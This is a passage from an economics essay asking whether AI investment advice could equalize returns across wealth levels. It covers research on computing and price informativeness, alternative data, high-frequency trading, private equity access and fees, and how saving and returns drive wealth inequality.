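Here γ is the investor's risk aversion, and M is what the extra computing gets out of the public records. The investor already knows the price p, her private clue s, and F, the results of basic analysis. I(payoff; M | p, s, F) is the amount by which M reduces her remaining uncertainty about the payoff. If everything follows a normal distribution, it equals

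½ × ln(variance of the payoff without M / variance with M)

This is the Grossman–Stiglitz condition rearranged, with computing in place of the signal.

The investor from the earlier example has $100,000 and a risk aversion of 0.00002 per dollar. A stronger model that reduces the variance of the payoff by 2 percent is worth 50,000 × ½ × ln(1/0.98), or about $505, to her. If other investors buy the same model and their trades put half of the information it can find into the price, the model reduces the variance by only 1 percent and is worth about $251 to her.

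Like other information, computing is worth more to the rich. An investor with $1 billion and the same attitude to percentage gains and losses would value the same model at $5.05 million at first and $2.51 million after others adopt it. Wider adoption roughly halves the value for both investors, but if the model costs $1 million a year, only the richer one has a reason to buy it.

Shimao simulated a market to estimate how much adoption might reduce the benefit. In each period, investors saw eight public economic indicators and received a private clue about the next dividend. Fifty-five percent of them also used a small neural network to analyze the previous 16 periods of public data. The rest relied on their clues and the price. Shimao compared markets in which none, half or all of the network users had switched to a larger network. In each market, both groups updated their forecasting rules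 six times, using prices their own trading had produced.

Shimao then added an investor too small to affect prices and calculated how much that investor would gain by using the larger network instead of the smaller one. A separate test measured how much more accurately each network predicted dividends when it was also given the current price.

| Share of the first group with the larger network | Benefit of upgrading | Reduction in the smaller network's error from seeing the price | Reduction in the larger network's error from seeing the price |
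|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0213 | 0.0480 | 0.0321 |
| 50% | 0.0160 | 0.0514 | 0.0308 |
| 100% | 0.0119 | 0.0539 | 0.0299 |

In the model, the monetary benefit of upgrading fell by 44 percent. Investors who kept the smaller network learned more from prices because other investors' stronger networks had helped to set them. Even before anyone upgraded, seeing the price closed nearly half of the accuracy gap between the two networks.

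This supports the equal-returns claim, since it describes a way for people who don't pay for computing to benefit from those who do. But the benefit of upgrading never reached zero, so investors with the larger network kept an advantage. The first investor to upgrade also gained about 1.8 times as much per period as someone who upgraded after the whole group had.

The 44 percent figure shouldn't be applied to real markets. The larger network had only 4,260 adjustable numbers, whereas commercial language models have billions. Shimao trained the networks from only three random starting points, though the benefit fell in all three cases. When Shimao extended the retraining to twelve rounds with fresh data, the investors' trading rules still had not settled. The benefit also excludes computing costs, so it can't be used to judge whether an upgrade is worth buying.

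A more basic limitation is that the simulation has only two sizes of network, so once everyone in the group has the larger one, nobody can buy anything better. But Jane Street and its rivals keep building larger systems, and a firm that always has the newest one might repeatedly gain the first adopter's advantage.

Shimao also looked for the effect in 58,807 quarterly earnings results from American companies. Adding the share price and two related measures reduced the error of a simple forecasting model by 0.60 percent and that of a more sophisticated one by 0.14 percent. The simple model gained more, as the theory predicts, but both improvements were tiny, so watching the price was a poor substitute for better analysis, at least for forecasting earnings.

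### Less private news in prices

Shimao's second finding is less encouraging. Suppose an investor visits a company's supplier and finds that orders are unexpectedly strong. If her AI has already inferred from public reports that sales are probably good, the visit changes her forecast less, so she buys fewer shares because of it. Less of her discovery then reaches the price. In Shimao's model, the number of shares she trades in response to a clue is proportional to

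β / (γ × v)

where β is how much the clue changes her forecast of the payoff and v is the uncertainty that remains. Better AI lowers β, which makes her trade less on the clue. It also lowers v, which makes her more confident and leads her to trade more. In the simulated neural market, the first effect was about three times as large as the second when the whole group upgraded.

In a separate calculation, Shimao measured how precisely prices reveal private news. The measure fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when some investors adopted stronger AI, then to 2.07 after investors retrained their models on the new prices, a total decline of 16 percent. Investors who never upgraded can cause much of the second drop, because they also learn from prices that the stronger models have changed.

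A small test with language models supports the same conclusion. Shimao gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same financial information about a company, plus a made-up private estimate of its next earnings. Across 50 cases, the newer model changed its forecast about 6 percent less than the older one in response to the private estimate.

The two findings mean that prices give ordinary investors more of the benefit of other people's analysis of public records, but less of the benefit of private facts that others have discovered. It isn't clear whether this makes private facts more valuable to their owners. Less of the information reaches other investors through prices, but those investors may already have inferred part of it using a good model.

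### Counting cars from space

Sam Walton, who founded Walmart, used to fly over his stores' parking lots and count the cars. In 2011 a company called RS Metrics began selling investors similar counts from satellite images. The buyers, usually hedge funds, typically paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for access and had to pay extra to process the data.

In *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025) studied parking-lot car counts for 44 large American retailers from 2011 to 2017 to find out who benefited. They calculated the share of each retailer's parking spaces that was full and compared it with the same quarter a year earlier. At Target, 26.4 percent of spaces were full in the third quarter of 2016, down from 26.9 percent. Fuller parking lots predicted higher sales, and emptier ones were an especially strong sign of trouble.

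The researchers then tested a simple strategy for the three days around each retailer's quarterly results: buying shares in the 25 percent of retailers whose parking lots had filled up the most and selling short the 25 percent whose lots had emptied the most. After adjusting for company size and valuation, the first group gained 1.66 percent and the second lost 3.10 percent, a difference of 4.76 percentage points.

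A fund that put $10 million into each side of this trade every quarter would have made about $1.9 million a year before trading costs. If the data cost $500,000, the fund could have paid for it and still made a good profit. A saver who put $10,000 into each side every quarter would have made about $1,900 a year, and the data would have cost her hundreds of times that. A better advisor would not have helped her, because it could not have counted the cars without the pictures.

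Short sellers seem to have used the data. In the five trading days before a retailer with emptier parking lots announced its results, they borrowed many more of its shares, while individual investors were buying the stock. Katona and colleagues also compared the retailers with similar ones that the satellites didn't cover. After the data went on sale, short sellers' trades predicted a covered retailer's results better, while individuals' purchases predicted them worse.

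Other people who traded these shares also paid more. In the weeks before results, the typical gap between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the quoted buying and selling prices widened by about 19 percent. Dealers probably widened it because they were more likely to be trading with someone better informed.

The comparison is imperfect because RS Metrics chose which retailers to cover, and those retailers may have differed from the others in ways that affected trading. The method for identifying individual investors' trades is also unreliable. It missed 65 percent of them in an experiment by other researchers. Katona and colleagues warn against concluding that short sellers took their profits directly from individuals.

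Prices did not become more informative right away. If they had, a retailer's share price would have moved more before it reported results and less afterwards. The researchers found no such change on average, but it did appear about three years after the data went on sale, as more investors adopted this kind of data. By then the first buyers had been able to profit for several years. Quartz, reporting on an early version of the study, expected the advantage to fade as new companies drove down the price of satellite images.

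Investors without the satellite images may get some compensation. *Is Information Risk Priced?*, a later study, used cloud cover to measure how exposed each retailer's shareholders were to investors with satellite data. Greater exposure predicted higher returns. One explanation is that investors pay less for a share when others may know more about it, so someone who buys and holds it earns slightly more. The people most likely to lose are those who trade just before a retailer reports its results, and a good AI advisor could at least warn them not to.

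### When data becomes abundant

The many new kinds of data include satellite images, card payments and social media posts. *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2025) uses a theoretical model to study what happens as such data multiplies. In the model, some fund managers search for patterns that predict what an asset will pay. Each search costs money and turns up a predictor of random quality, and managers stop when they find one that is good enough.

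Cheaper computing narrows the gap between the best and worst managers, because managers can afford to search for longer and stop accepting weak predictors. More data makes the best predictors better. At first this also encourages managers to search for longer, but those who find an excellent predictor trade on it heavily, which moves the price and leaves less profit for everyone else. Eventually many managers decide that further searching isn't worth the cost and settle for weaker predictors, and the gap widens again.

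In both cases prices become more informative, and managers' average trading profits eventually fall. The model therefore predicts that this advantage will shrink for the typical fund, though a few lucky or skilled funds may pull further ahead. It compares markets after everyone has adjusted and doesn't predict how long adjustment takes, so it doesn't conflict with the three-year delay that Katona and colleagues found.

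### Races that last microseconds

Investors can catch up on data and computing power by buying what their rivals have. Speed is different because somebody always comes first. The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim made this argument in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015).

Suppose a dealer is offering to sell a share for $100 when news arrives that makes it worth $100.02. Ten trading firms see the news at the same instant and send orders to buy, while the dealer sends a message to withdraw the offer. Exchanges process messages one at a time. If a buyer's order arrives before the dealer's message, the buyer makes two cents a share at the dealer's expense. This happens even if all ten firms have identical equipment and everyone has the same information. Dealers make up for these losses by charging everyone slightly more to trade, and firms keep spending money to be faster than one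 another.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for a brief interval and process them together in an auction. Firms whose orders arrived a millionth of a second apart would then have to compete on price. They also estimated that one speed race, to profit from price gaps between a futures contract on the S&P 500 and a fund that tracks the index, was worth about $75 million a year. In *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, Romero (2015) mentions critics' fear that fast trading is unfair to investors who can't afford the equipment.

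The scale of high-speed trading races was hard to measure because ordinary market data records only the winners. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used nine weeks of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including those that arrived too late. Firms raced to trade each large company's shares an average of 537 times a day. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). These races accounted for about 22 percent of the trading in these shares, and six firms won 82 percent of the races.

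The average race between high-speed traders was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. They extrapolated that total from nine weeks of data on one exchange, so it is uncertain. They also estimate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17 percent.

The speed races cost investors about 0.005 percent of the value of what they trade, or 50 cents on a $10,000 purchase. Someone whose trades over a year added up to 250 times the value of her portfolio would lose about 1.25 percent of it, but a person who buys an index fund and keeps it for decades will never notice the cost. Speed can therefore explain almost none of the return gap between richer and poorer savers, though it makes a few firms very rich.

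AI advisors are unlikely to change this. A language model takes far longer than 10 microseconds to produce a single word, so it could not compete in these races even if its owner had the fastest connection. Exchanges' rules create the profits, so they can persist however widely the technology spreads, but they would disappear if exchanges adopted the auctions.

### Who keeps the profits

The effect of a fund's advantage in computing or data on the distribution of wealth depends on whether its clients or its managers and staff get the money. D. E. Shaw, one of the best-known computer-driven hedge fund firms, charges clients of its Composite Fund 3 percent of their money a year, another 0.23 percent for expenses, and 35 percent of the profits. According to a Bloomberg report that Butcher cites, the firm has told clients it will add a 0.12 percent technology surcharge.

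If the firm takes its share of the profits after subtracting the other charges, the fund has to earn about 14.1 percent for its clients to earn 7 percent. In this example, about half of what the fund earns from its computers and research goes to the firm. Someone with an index fund that costs almost nothing earns 7 percent when the market does. The hedge fund may still be worth having if it makes money in years when shares fall.

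Competition could force managers to charge less. In an earlier version of their paper, Dugast and Foucault (2023) worked out that managers who search for patterns in data can charge only enough to make the work worthwhile, because clients can easily find equally promising ones. Managers with rare skills can charge more, but cheaper computing weakens their position because it improves what the other managers can offer. If AI makes research skills common, clients should therefore keep more of the profits. But if the scarce resource is a data center or exclusive data, its owner may be able to charge as much as a star manager does now.

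Staff also take a large share. Starting pay at some hedge funds and trading firms exceeds $800,000 a year, although Butcher suggests the cost of data centers may bring it down. If so, some of the money would go to the companies that sell computing power. Anyone with a broad index fund owns part of Google and Amazon, which rent it to several of these firms.

The trading firms are harder to invest in. Jane Street, Hudson River Trading and XTX mostly trade with their own money and don't sell shares to the public, so their profits go mainly to their owners and employees. An AI advisor could explain to savers how these firms make money, but savers still could not buy shares in them.

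## Investments that advice cannot open

Ordinary savers can't buy shares in Jane Street. Like most start-ups and many established businesses, it is private, meaning that its shares don't trade on a public exchange. Outsiders mostly invest in private companies through private equity funds. Buyout funds buy established companies, often with borrowed money, and venture capital funds buy stakes in young ones. Funds of funds spread their clients' money across several such funds. If private equity earns more than public shares and only rich people can get into it, equally good advice won't produce equal returns.

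### What keeps small savers out

The most visible barrier is legal. In the United States, private funds can generally sell only to "accredited investors". According to *Democratizing Private Markets?* (Balloch, Mainardi and colleagues, 2026), a person qualifies with an income of at least $200,000 for two years ($300,000 with a spouse), with $1 million in wealth besides their main home, or with one of a few professional licenses. A fund that doesn't advertise can also admit up to 35 people who don't qualify.

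Someone who qualifies may still be unable to meet the minimum investment. Funds for pension plans and other institutions often require at least $5 million. Those aimed at individuals may have minimums of $100,000 to $250,000, and some online platforms accept less. Funds often last 10 to 15 years, and investors usually can't withdraw early. A household with $1 million that put $100,000 into each of three funds would have 30 percent of its wealth tied up and would still depend heavily on three managers.

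Somebody also has to check the fund by reading its contracts, talking to its past investors and judging whether its good results were luck. Like data and computing, this is a fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of a small investor's money. AI could make it much cheaper, since a lot of the work is reading documents.

Even a well-informed investor needs a founder or fund manager to accept her money. A founder with several offers tends to choose backers who can introduce customers, help with hiring and invest more later. Fund managers can be choosy too. Balloch and colleagues explain that small investors bring in less money, cost more to serve per dollar and are more likely to want their money back early.

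### Why more companies stay private

Private firms held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today, according to Trammell and Patel. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) report in *Public to Private Equity in the United States* that the number of public companies has fallen by about half since 1996.

Trammell and Patel attribute the shift mainly to intangible assets, such as software and unpublished research. Outsiders can estimate what a factory is worth, but they can't easily value a secret chip design, and publishing the design would help the company's competitors. Small investors who can't inspect the design will pay less for the shares than large ones who can, so the company sells to the large ones. Trammell and Patel expect intangibles to become more important as technology advances. They also argue that extreme inequality would weaken the case for going public. Companies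 accept the costs of a public listing to reach more investors, but if a few people owned nearly everything, everyone else's savings would be too small to justify those costs.

AI companies may break this pattern and go public, because they need so much money. Mauboussin and Callahan note that young companies used to rely on intangibles and need relatively little capital, but that AI start-ups are spending huge sums. Industrial companies had similar needs after World War II, and many went public to pay for their growth. The number of American public companies rose about fivefold between 1946 and 1976. Savers can also own part of a private company indirectly. Anyone whose index fund holds Microsoft, for example, has a small interest in OpenAI.

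Rich people's money also helps companies stay private. Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2026), in *Private Capital Markets and Inequality*, found that wealthy Americans' share of early-stage funding tripled between 2004 and 2022. They used the expansion of a tax break to estimate that this money made start-ups 5.6 percent more likely to stay private.

### How much exclusive access could matter

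The richest 1 percent of Americans owned 23.2 percent of the country's wealth in 1979 and 35.8 percent in 2015. *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* (Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist, 2026) attributes between half and two-thirds of this increase to the top 1 percent's exclusive access to private companies' inventions.

By one estimate, private firms' share of the value of innovation rose from 16.5 percent in 1979 to 38.9 percent in 2015. The value of innovation here is the estimated worth of companies' new patents minus what the companies spent on research. A public company's patent is valued from the movement in its share price when the patent office grants the patent. A private company's patent is valued from features such as how often later patents cite it.

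Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist put these figures into a model of how wealth grows. Everyone benefits from public companies' inventions in proportion to their wealth, but only the richest 1 percent benefit from private companies' inventions. Each year their wealth therefore grows faster than other people's by

extra growth = (1 − t) × p × (V/W) / s

Here t is the tax rate on capital gains and p is private firms' share of the value of innovation. V/W is the value of a year's innovation relative to all household wealth, and s is the top 1 percent's share of that wealth. Since the 1990s, (1 − t) × p × (V/W) has been around 1 percent a year. If s is 32 percent, the top 1 percent's wealth grows about 3 percentage points a year faster (1 / 0.32).

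The table compares the actual rise in the top 1 percent's share with several versions of the model, all of which start at 23.2 percent in 1979.

| Who benefits from private companies' inventions | Top 1 percent's share of wealth in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Actual figure | 35.8% |
| Everyone, so that all earn the same average return | 24.2% |
| Only the top 1 percent | 32.0% |
| Only the top 1 percent, with private firms' share of innovation fixed at its 1979 level | 27.3% |
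| Everyone with at least $1 million | 27.5% |
| Everyone with at least $1 million in 1979 dollars | 30.3% |

The fifth row simulates the accredited-investor rule. In 1979, $1 million in wealth put someone in the top 1 percent, but inflation has since let many more people qualify. If the rule had been the only barrier, inequality would have risen much less than it did. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist conclude that something else keeps most people out. Ownership data support this, since the top 1 percent have held more than half of all private business equity throughout the period, even as more people qualified.

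*Discussion of Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* (Nukala, 2026) raises several objections. The top 1 percent own most private business equity, but not all of it. The value of private patents comes from a formula fitted to public companies, so it rises whenever the stock market values inventions more highly, and falling interest rates alone could have doubled valuations. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because growing fortunes may provide the money that lets firms stay private, as Gocmen and colleagues' results suggest. Nukala therefore calls the two-thirds figure a projection rather than a causal estimate. She also cites a 2024 study by Canipek, which found that the accredited-investor rule does explain part of the rise in inequality.

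The model also doesn't separate founders from investors. Much private business equity belongs to the people who started the companies, and a saver with full access to private equity funds would not have received the founders' gains. Gocmen and colleagues' estimate comes closer to measuring what better access for investors might have changed. They attribute 26 percent of the growth in the top 0.5 percent's share of wealth between 2010 and 2022 to wealthy individuals' unusually high returns on early-stage investments.

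### What wealthy investors earn in private funds

Balloch and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much advice matters once people can invest. They examined 17,886 investors at 745 advisory firms, using records from Addepar, the wealth managers' platform that Balloch and Richers studied. These investors held 4,593 private funds that raised money between 2000 and 2020.

The study measures success by public market equivalent (PME), which compares a fund's payoff with what the same money would have become in public shares. Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into a fund and gets back $180,000 after fees six years later. If the same money in public shares would have grown to $160,000, the PME is 180 / 160, or about 1.13. When a fund pays out several times, the calculation adjusts each payment for market returns between payments.

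Balloch and colleagues also adjusted for risk. They estimated a beta of 1.37 for venture capital, so a venture fund has to beat the market by a wide margin in good times to earn an adjusted PME above 1. The adjustment lowered the average venture fund's PME from 1.23 to 1.01. The average for buyout funds, whose beta was close to 1, fell only from 1.25 to 1.21.

On average, individuals' funds did about as well as those of pension funds and other institutions. But results varied with wealth.

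| Investor's wealth | Average number of private funds | PME, all funds | PME, buyout | PME, venture capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $3 million | 1.9 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| $3–10 million | 2.3 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| $10–30 million | 3.4 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.04 |
| $30–100 million | 5.6 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| Over $100 million | 10.7 | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.03 |

The gap of 9 percentage points between the top and bottom groups builds up over the life of an investment. It comes to about 1.4 points a year if the money is invested for six years on average. Even the bottom group has an average of $1.7 million, so we can't tell from the study how people with $10,000 would do.

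Balloch and colleagues compared investors in several steps to find the source of the gap. When they limited the influence of extreme results, the gap was 7.5 points. It fell to 5.2 points among funds of the same type and year, and to 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, among clients of the same advisory firm. The advisor accounts for about 75 percent of the 5.2 points, or a little over half of the 7.5. The second share may be too low, because advisors also influence which types of fund their clients buy and when.

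Most advisors seem to put all their clients into the same funds. The choice of advisor explained 64 percent of the variation in results among private funds of the same type and year, compared with 27 percent for public shares. Some of the 64 percent may be automatic, because when an advisor has only one client in a type of fund, that client's result is the advisor's average. But the 27 percent could be inflated in the same way, so this effect probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

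### Good judgment or good connections

This looks like strong support for the equal-returns claim, because if poorer investors earn less due to worse advisors, an AI advisor as good as the best human one could close most of the gap. But that depends on whether the best advisors are better at judging funds or just better connected, since AI can make good judgment widely available more easily than good connections.

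Balloch and colleagues think judgment matters more than connections. They ranked advisors by how their earlier choices had performed. Clients of the top quarter went on to beat clients of the bottom quarter by about 14 points of PME, nearly three times the 5.2-point gap between rich and poor. If connections explained the 14-point gap, an advisor's past success should matter less for funds that are easy to get into. But it mattered about as much for managers' first funds, which have fewer established investors to favor, and for funds with minimums below $1 million. It mattered even more for stakes of less than $100,000.

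Balloch and colleagues also found no significant effect of past success in oversubscribed funds, where connections should matter most. This test is less convincing. They counted a fund as oversubscribed only if it raised more than its target, which leaves out funds that stuck to their target and turned investors away. The estimate was also imprecise, so the test could have missed a sizable effect. New funds can also be hard to get into, for instance when the founder was a star at another firm.

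Good advisors are hard to find even for the very rich. Together, people with over $100 million had more than a third of their private-fund money with advisors in the bottom half of the ranking. Track records are rarely public, and it takes years to learn how a fund has done. An AI advisor with access to many clients' records could compare funds better than most people can. But it would face the same delay, and Balloch and colleagues cite research showing that skilled fund managers are hard to distinguish from lucky ones.

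The strongest case for AI here may be its price. The PMEs above already include the funds' standard fees, typically 2 percent a year plus 20 percent of profits, but investors often pay more. About a fifth of investments carried an access fee to a platform or other intermediary, typically 1.9 percent of the money invested. Fund managers also gave their richest clients better terms, worth 3 to 4 points of PME. The largest extra cost was the advisor's own fee, which Balloch and colleagues had to simulate from one large firm's price list. Under that list, someone with $200,000 in private funds pays 1.75 percent a year, while someone with $108 million pays about 0.52 percent.

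Together, these costs widen the gap between the richest and poorest investors by more than half. They also lower the poorest group's average PME below 1, so these investors would have done better in public shares. A cheap AI advisor could remove much of the advisory fee, but not the discounts that fund managers give to their biggest clients.

### When everyone wants the same fund

Even if the best advisors succeed through good judgment alone, their clients' results don't show what would happen if everyone had such an advisor. A quarter of the venture funds in the study had a PME below 0.61, and the best 1 percent had one above 4.5. Those exceptional returns come from a few companies that grow enormously, and each company needs only a limited amount of money.

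Suppose there are ten venture funds, each with room for $100 million. The best has a PME of 1.60 and the other nine have PMEs of 0.95. Rich investors have $200 million to invest and everyone else has $800 million. At first, only the rich have good advisors. They fill the best fund and put their other $100 million into the rest, for an average PME of (160 + 95) / 200, or about 1.28. Everyone else gets 0.95.

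Now suppose everyone gets an AI advisor that can identify the best fund. Investors try to put all $1 billion into a fund with room for $100 million. The advisors recommend putting the rest into public shares, which have a PME of 1 by definition. The outcome depends on what the fund's manager does.

| Situation | PME for the rich | PME for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rich have good advisors | 1.28 | 0.95 |
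| Everyone has a good advisor, and the fund favors the rich | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Everyone has a good advisor, and the fund takes the same proportion of each investor's money | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Everyone has a good advisor, and the fund raises its fees until it is no better than public shares | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Good advice helps ordinary investors in every case because it keeps them out of bad funds, which any number of people can avoid. But if the fund favors its rich clients, nearly all of the gap remains. If it raises its fees, returns become equal because the manager keeps the extra $60 million. If it accepts the whole $1 billion but has only $100 million worth of exceptional companies to buy and puts the rest into ordinary ones, everyone gets about 1.06.

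A manager would find it troublesome to take everyone's money in proportion if that meant dealing with a million small investors. An intermediary could pool their savings and invest as a single large client, which Trammell and Patel think is one way AI might help. The investors would get better terms together than alone, but the intermediary would still have to persuade the manager to accept their money.

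How well this example fits reality depends on whether the best advisors beat the others by finding exceptional funds or by avoiding bad ones. Balloch and colleagues report only average results for each group of advisors, which don't show which it is. If the best advisors succeed mostly by avoiding bad funds, shared advice could spread most of the benefit.

### Whether private equity still beats public shares

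Some recent evidence suggests that private equity no longer earns more than public shares, in which case small savers lose little by being shut out of it. In a 2026 working paper summarized by the investment firm Alpha Architect, Nori Gerardo Lietz of Harvard finds that private equity's alpha relative to the S&P 500 has been close to zero or negative over the past 15 years. Managers who did well with one fund used to do well with the next, but this pattern has largely disappeared. That would make good funds harder for any advisor, human or AI, to identify.

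A private equity industry report, described by Randall (2026) in *Private equity leads public pension returns for 14th straight year*, found that private equity earned the typical American public pension fund 13.2 percent a year over ten years, more than public shares did. Lietz argues that such comparisons can mislead because they don't properly account for when investors put money in and got it back. When the data firm PitchBook compared each payment with an equivalent S&P 500 investment made at the same time, most of the advantage vanished. Munnell, in *Workers Do Not Need Private Equity in their 401(k) Plans*, also concludes that private equity has not produced high returns for state and local pension plans.

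Balloch and colleagues found more favorable results than Lietz, at least for buyout funds. Some of the difference may be due to timing, because their sample includes funds from as far back as 2000 and competition for deals has grown since. If the advantage has faded, the average private fund contributes little to the return gap between rich and poor, and most of the remaining gap comes from the few exceptional funds and from founders' own shares.

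Savers can also buy shares in the public companies that manage private equity funds. Lietz found that a group of these companies outperformed their own main funds over both five and ten years. Shareholders benefit from the fees that the funds' clients pay, but they take more risk because the shares can fall sharply when markets do.

### What new rules would open

American regulators are trying to open private markets to more people. On December 8, 2026, the Labor Department finalized a rule on 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many Americans have through their employers. Employers choose which funds to offer, and many have avoided private assets for fear of lawsuits. *DOL finalizes 401(k) rule easing path to private market investments* (Almazora, 2026) reports that employers will have legal protection if they properly consider a fund's performance, fees, liquidity (how easily savers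 can get their money out), valuation, benchmark and complexity. The rule takes effect 65 days after its official publication.

Most savers won't need an advisor to invest in private assets. Officials expect these assets to arrive inside target-date funds, which shift toward safer investments as a saver nears retirement and are often the default for workers who don't choose a fund. Several fund managers are considering putting 5 to 15 percent of such funds into private markets, which would add about 0.05 to 0.15 percentage points to annual costs, according to CNBC, as cited in The Rupture Brief's *Labor Department Shields 401(k) Sponsors That Add Private Equity and Crypto* (2026).

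These figures imply an extra cost of about 1 percentage point a year on the private part of the fund. Suppose a target-date fund that would otherwise earn 7 percent a year moves 10 percent of its money from public shares into private assets. If the private assets beat the shares by 3 points a year before the extra cost, the fund earns 7.2 percent, and $10,000 grows over 30 years to about $80,500 instead of $76,100. If they only match the shares before that cost, the fund earns 6.9 percent and the saver has about $74,000.

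Forecasts of the benefits of private assets vary. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers argues that workers have been missing out on growth and diversification. The Investment Company Institute, whose members sell funds, found in a simulation that a 20 percent allocation to private assets would leave the typical saver with a "materially higher" balance after 40 years, Almazora reports. Morningstar found only modest gains in a simulation based on more than 265,000 real 401(k) savers, according to Financial Planning's *Do 'modest' private market returns justify the added complexity?*. Morningstar modeled the kind of fund that 401(k) plans would probably use, which lets investors withdraw some money at regular intervals.

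The accredited-investor rule may change too. On September 30, the SEC (2026), which regulates American investment markets, asked for comments on letting people qualify by passing an exam or by holding credentials such as an accountant's license. The exam would have roughly 75 questions, take two hours and cost about $100, according to *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets* (Hunter, 2026). An AI advisor could help a client study for the exam, but she would still need the $100,000 that many funds require.

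A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July would let people qualify as accredited investors by getting professional advice from a registered advisor or broker (Almazora, 2026, *New bill would let advisers unlock accredited investor status for clients*). If the bill passes and a registered firm's AI counts as professional advice, shared AI advice could remove the legal barrier for many people, though fund managers could still turn them down.

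Small savers may also be offered the funds that better-connected investors don't want, a risk that Balloch and colleagues mention. In early results, fifteen of the largest private funds aimed at individuals had a median return of 11.97 percent in 2025, while the S&P 500 returned 17.43 percent, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project (2026), a group critical of the industry. One year is too short to judge the funds by, and private funds often lag when public shares rise quickly. But a saver choosing among them would benefit from an AI advisor that could compare their fees with an index fund's and would recommend the index fund if it were the better choice.

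## Whether equal returns would reduce wealth inequality

Even if all these barriers were removed and every saver earned the same return on every dollar, the wealth of rich and poor would not automatically converge. With nothing added or withdrawn, any portfolio earning an annual return of r grows by a factor of (1 + r)^t over t years. The ratio between two portfolios therefore stays the same, while the difference in dollars keeps growing.

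In practice people also spend some of their returns and save some of their wages. The table shows one saver who starts with $10,000 and another who starts with $1 million. Both earn 5 percent a year, except in the last row.

| What happens over 30 years | Poorer saver ends with | Richer saver ends with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reinvest all their returns | $43,200 | $4.32 million | 100 |
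| The poorer saver reinvests 20% of her returns, the richer one 80% | $13,500 | $3.24 million | 241 |
| Both reinvest everything, and the poorer saver adds $5,000 a year from her wages | $375,000 | $4.32 million | 11.5 |
| The same, but the poorer saver earns only 3% | $262,000 | $4.32 million | 16.5 |

In the first row, the gap grows from $990,000 to about $4.3 million. In the last two rows, raising the poorer saver's return from 3 to 5 percent cuts the ratio from 16.5 to 11.5, so equal returns do help, but saving from wages helps her far more. A higher return does nothing for someone with no savings, and Trammell and Patel note that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

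### When wages no longer help people catch up

In the automated economy that Trammell and Patel imagine, almost all income comes from capital, so the third row of the table would no longer be possible for most people. They guess that even if everyone had the same returns, saving rates and taxes, the Gini coefficient for income would settle at around 0.95. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The US figure, before taxes and benefits, is 0.42, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63.

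Wealth inequality would keep growing even with equal returns if people saved at different rates. Trammell and Patel assume that the best AI advisors make every investment decision and that people are equally willing to take risk. Someone who saves more than her neighbor will then own more capital next year, earn more from it and pull further ahead. In the past, they argue, this process limited itself because returns fell and wages rose when the rich accumulated more machines than there were workers to use them. Robots that can do all the work would remove that limit.

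Higher returns would also make wealth diverge faster between families that reinvest different shares of their returns. If two families start equally rich, and one reinvests 90 percent of its returns while the other reinvests 80 percent, the first becomes twice as rich as the second in about 145 years at a 5 percent return, and in 29 years at a 30 percent return. Trammell and Patel think returns after full automation would probably be many times higher than 5 percent.

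Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that capital would ever take nearly all income, because rapid progress makes machines obsolete quickly. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return for waiting, a new machine has to produce 33 percent of its cost annually to be worth building. People stop accumulating capital once there is so much of it that another machine would produce less than this. Capital's share of income might then stop at 70 or 80 percent, which would leave workers some wages to save. But this argument is about the split of income between capital and labor, and it doesn't rule out a widening wealth gap between patient and impatient savers.

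### How much saving matters today

Norwegian records suggest that saving already matters at least as much as returns. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* (Hubmer, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2026) traces households back up to 26 years. Among households aged 50 to 54, the richest 0.1 percent owned 124 times the national average. They had saved about 80 percent of their lifetime income, compared with about 20 percent for households with wealth somewhat above the median.

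Hubmer and colleagues then recalculated these fortunes, changing one factor at a time. With the returns of middle-wealth households, the richest group would have had 31 times the average wealth. With middle-wealth saving rates, it would have had only about 9 times the average. These effects overlap, because a high return adds more wealth when it is reinvested, so they averaged the results over every order in which the factors could be changed. They attribute 39 percent of the wealth gap between the top group and the middle to saving, 33 percent to inheritance, 25 percent to returns and 3 percent to wages.

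Saving and returns are hard to separate, though. Income in this study includes gains the owner hasn't cashed in, so an entrepreneur whose company doubles in value counts as a heavy saver if she keeps it. Van Langenhove finds that capital gains dominate saving among the wealthy, and takes this as support for theories that emphasize unequal returns. The calculation also leaves out how people would respond to different returns. Someone who earned less on her business might well have saved less too.

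In the United States, saving seems to differ more between the highest earners and everyone else than between middle and low earners. *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compares people's wealth with their lifetime earnings. The ratio is consistently high only in the top one or two tenths of lifetime earners. When accumulated capital gains are excluded from wealth, the ratio is still high in the top tenth but flat over most of the distribution.

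In many models of inequality, unequal returns are the main cause. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, gives each household its own return, which tends to stay high or low for years. The spread of these returns largely determines how concentrated wealth becomes, so narrowing it should make the simulated economy more equal. That conclusion may depend on treating returns as outside a household's control.

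### How narrower return gaps could increase inequality

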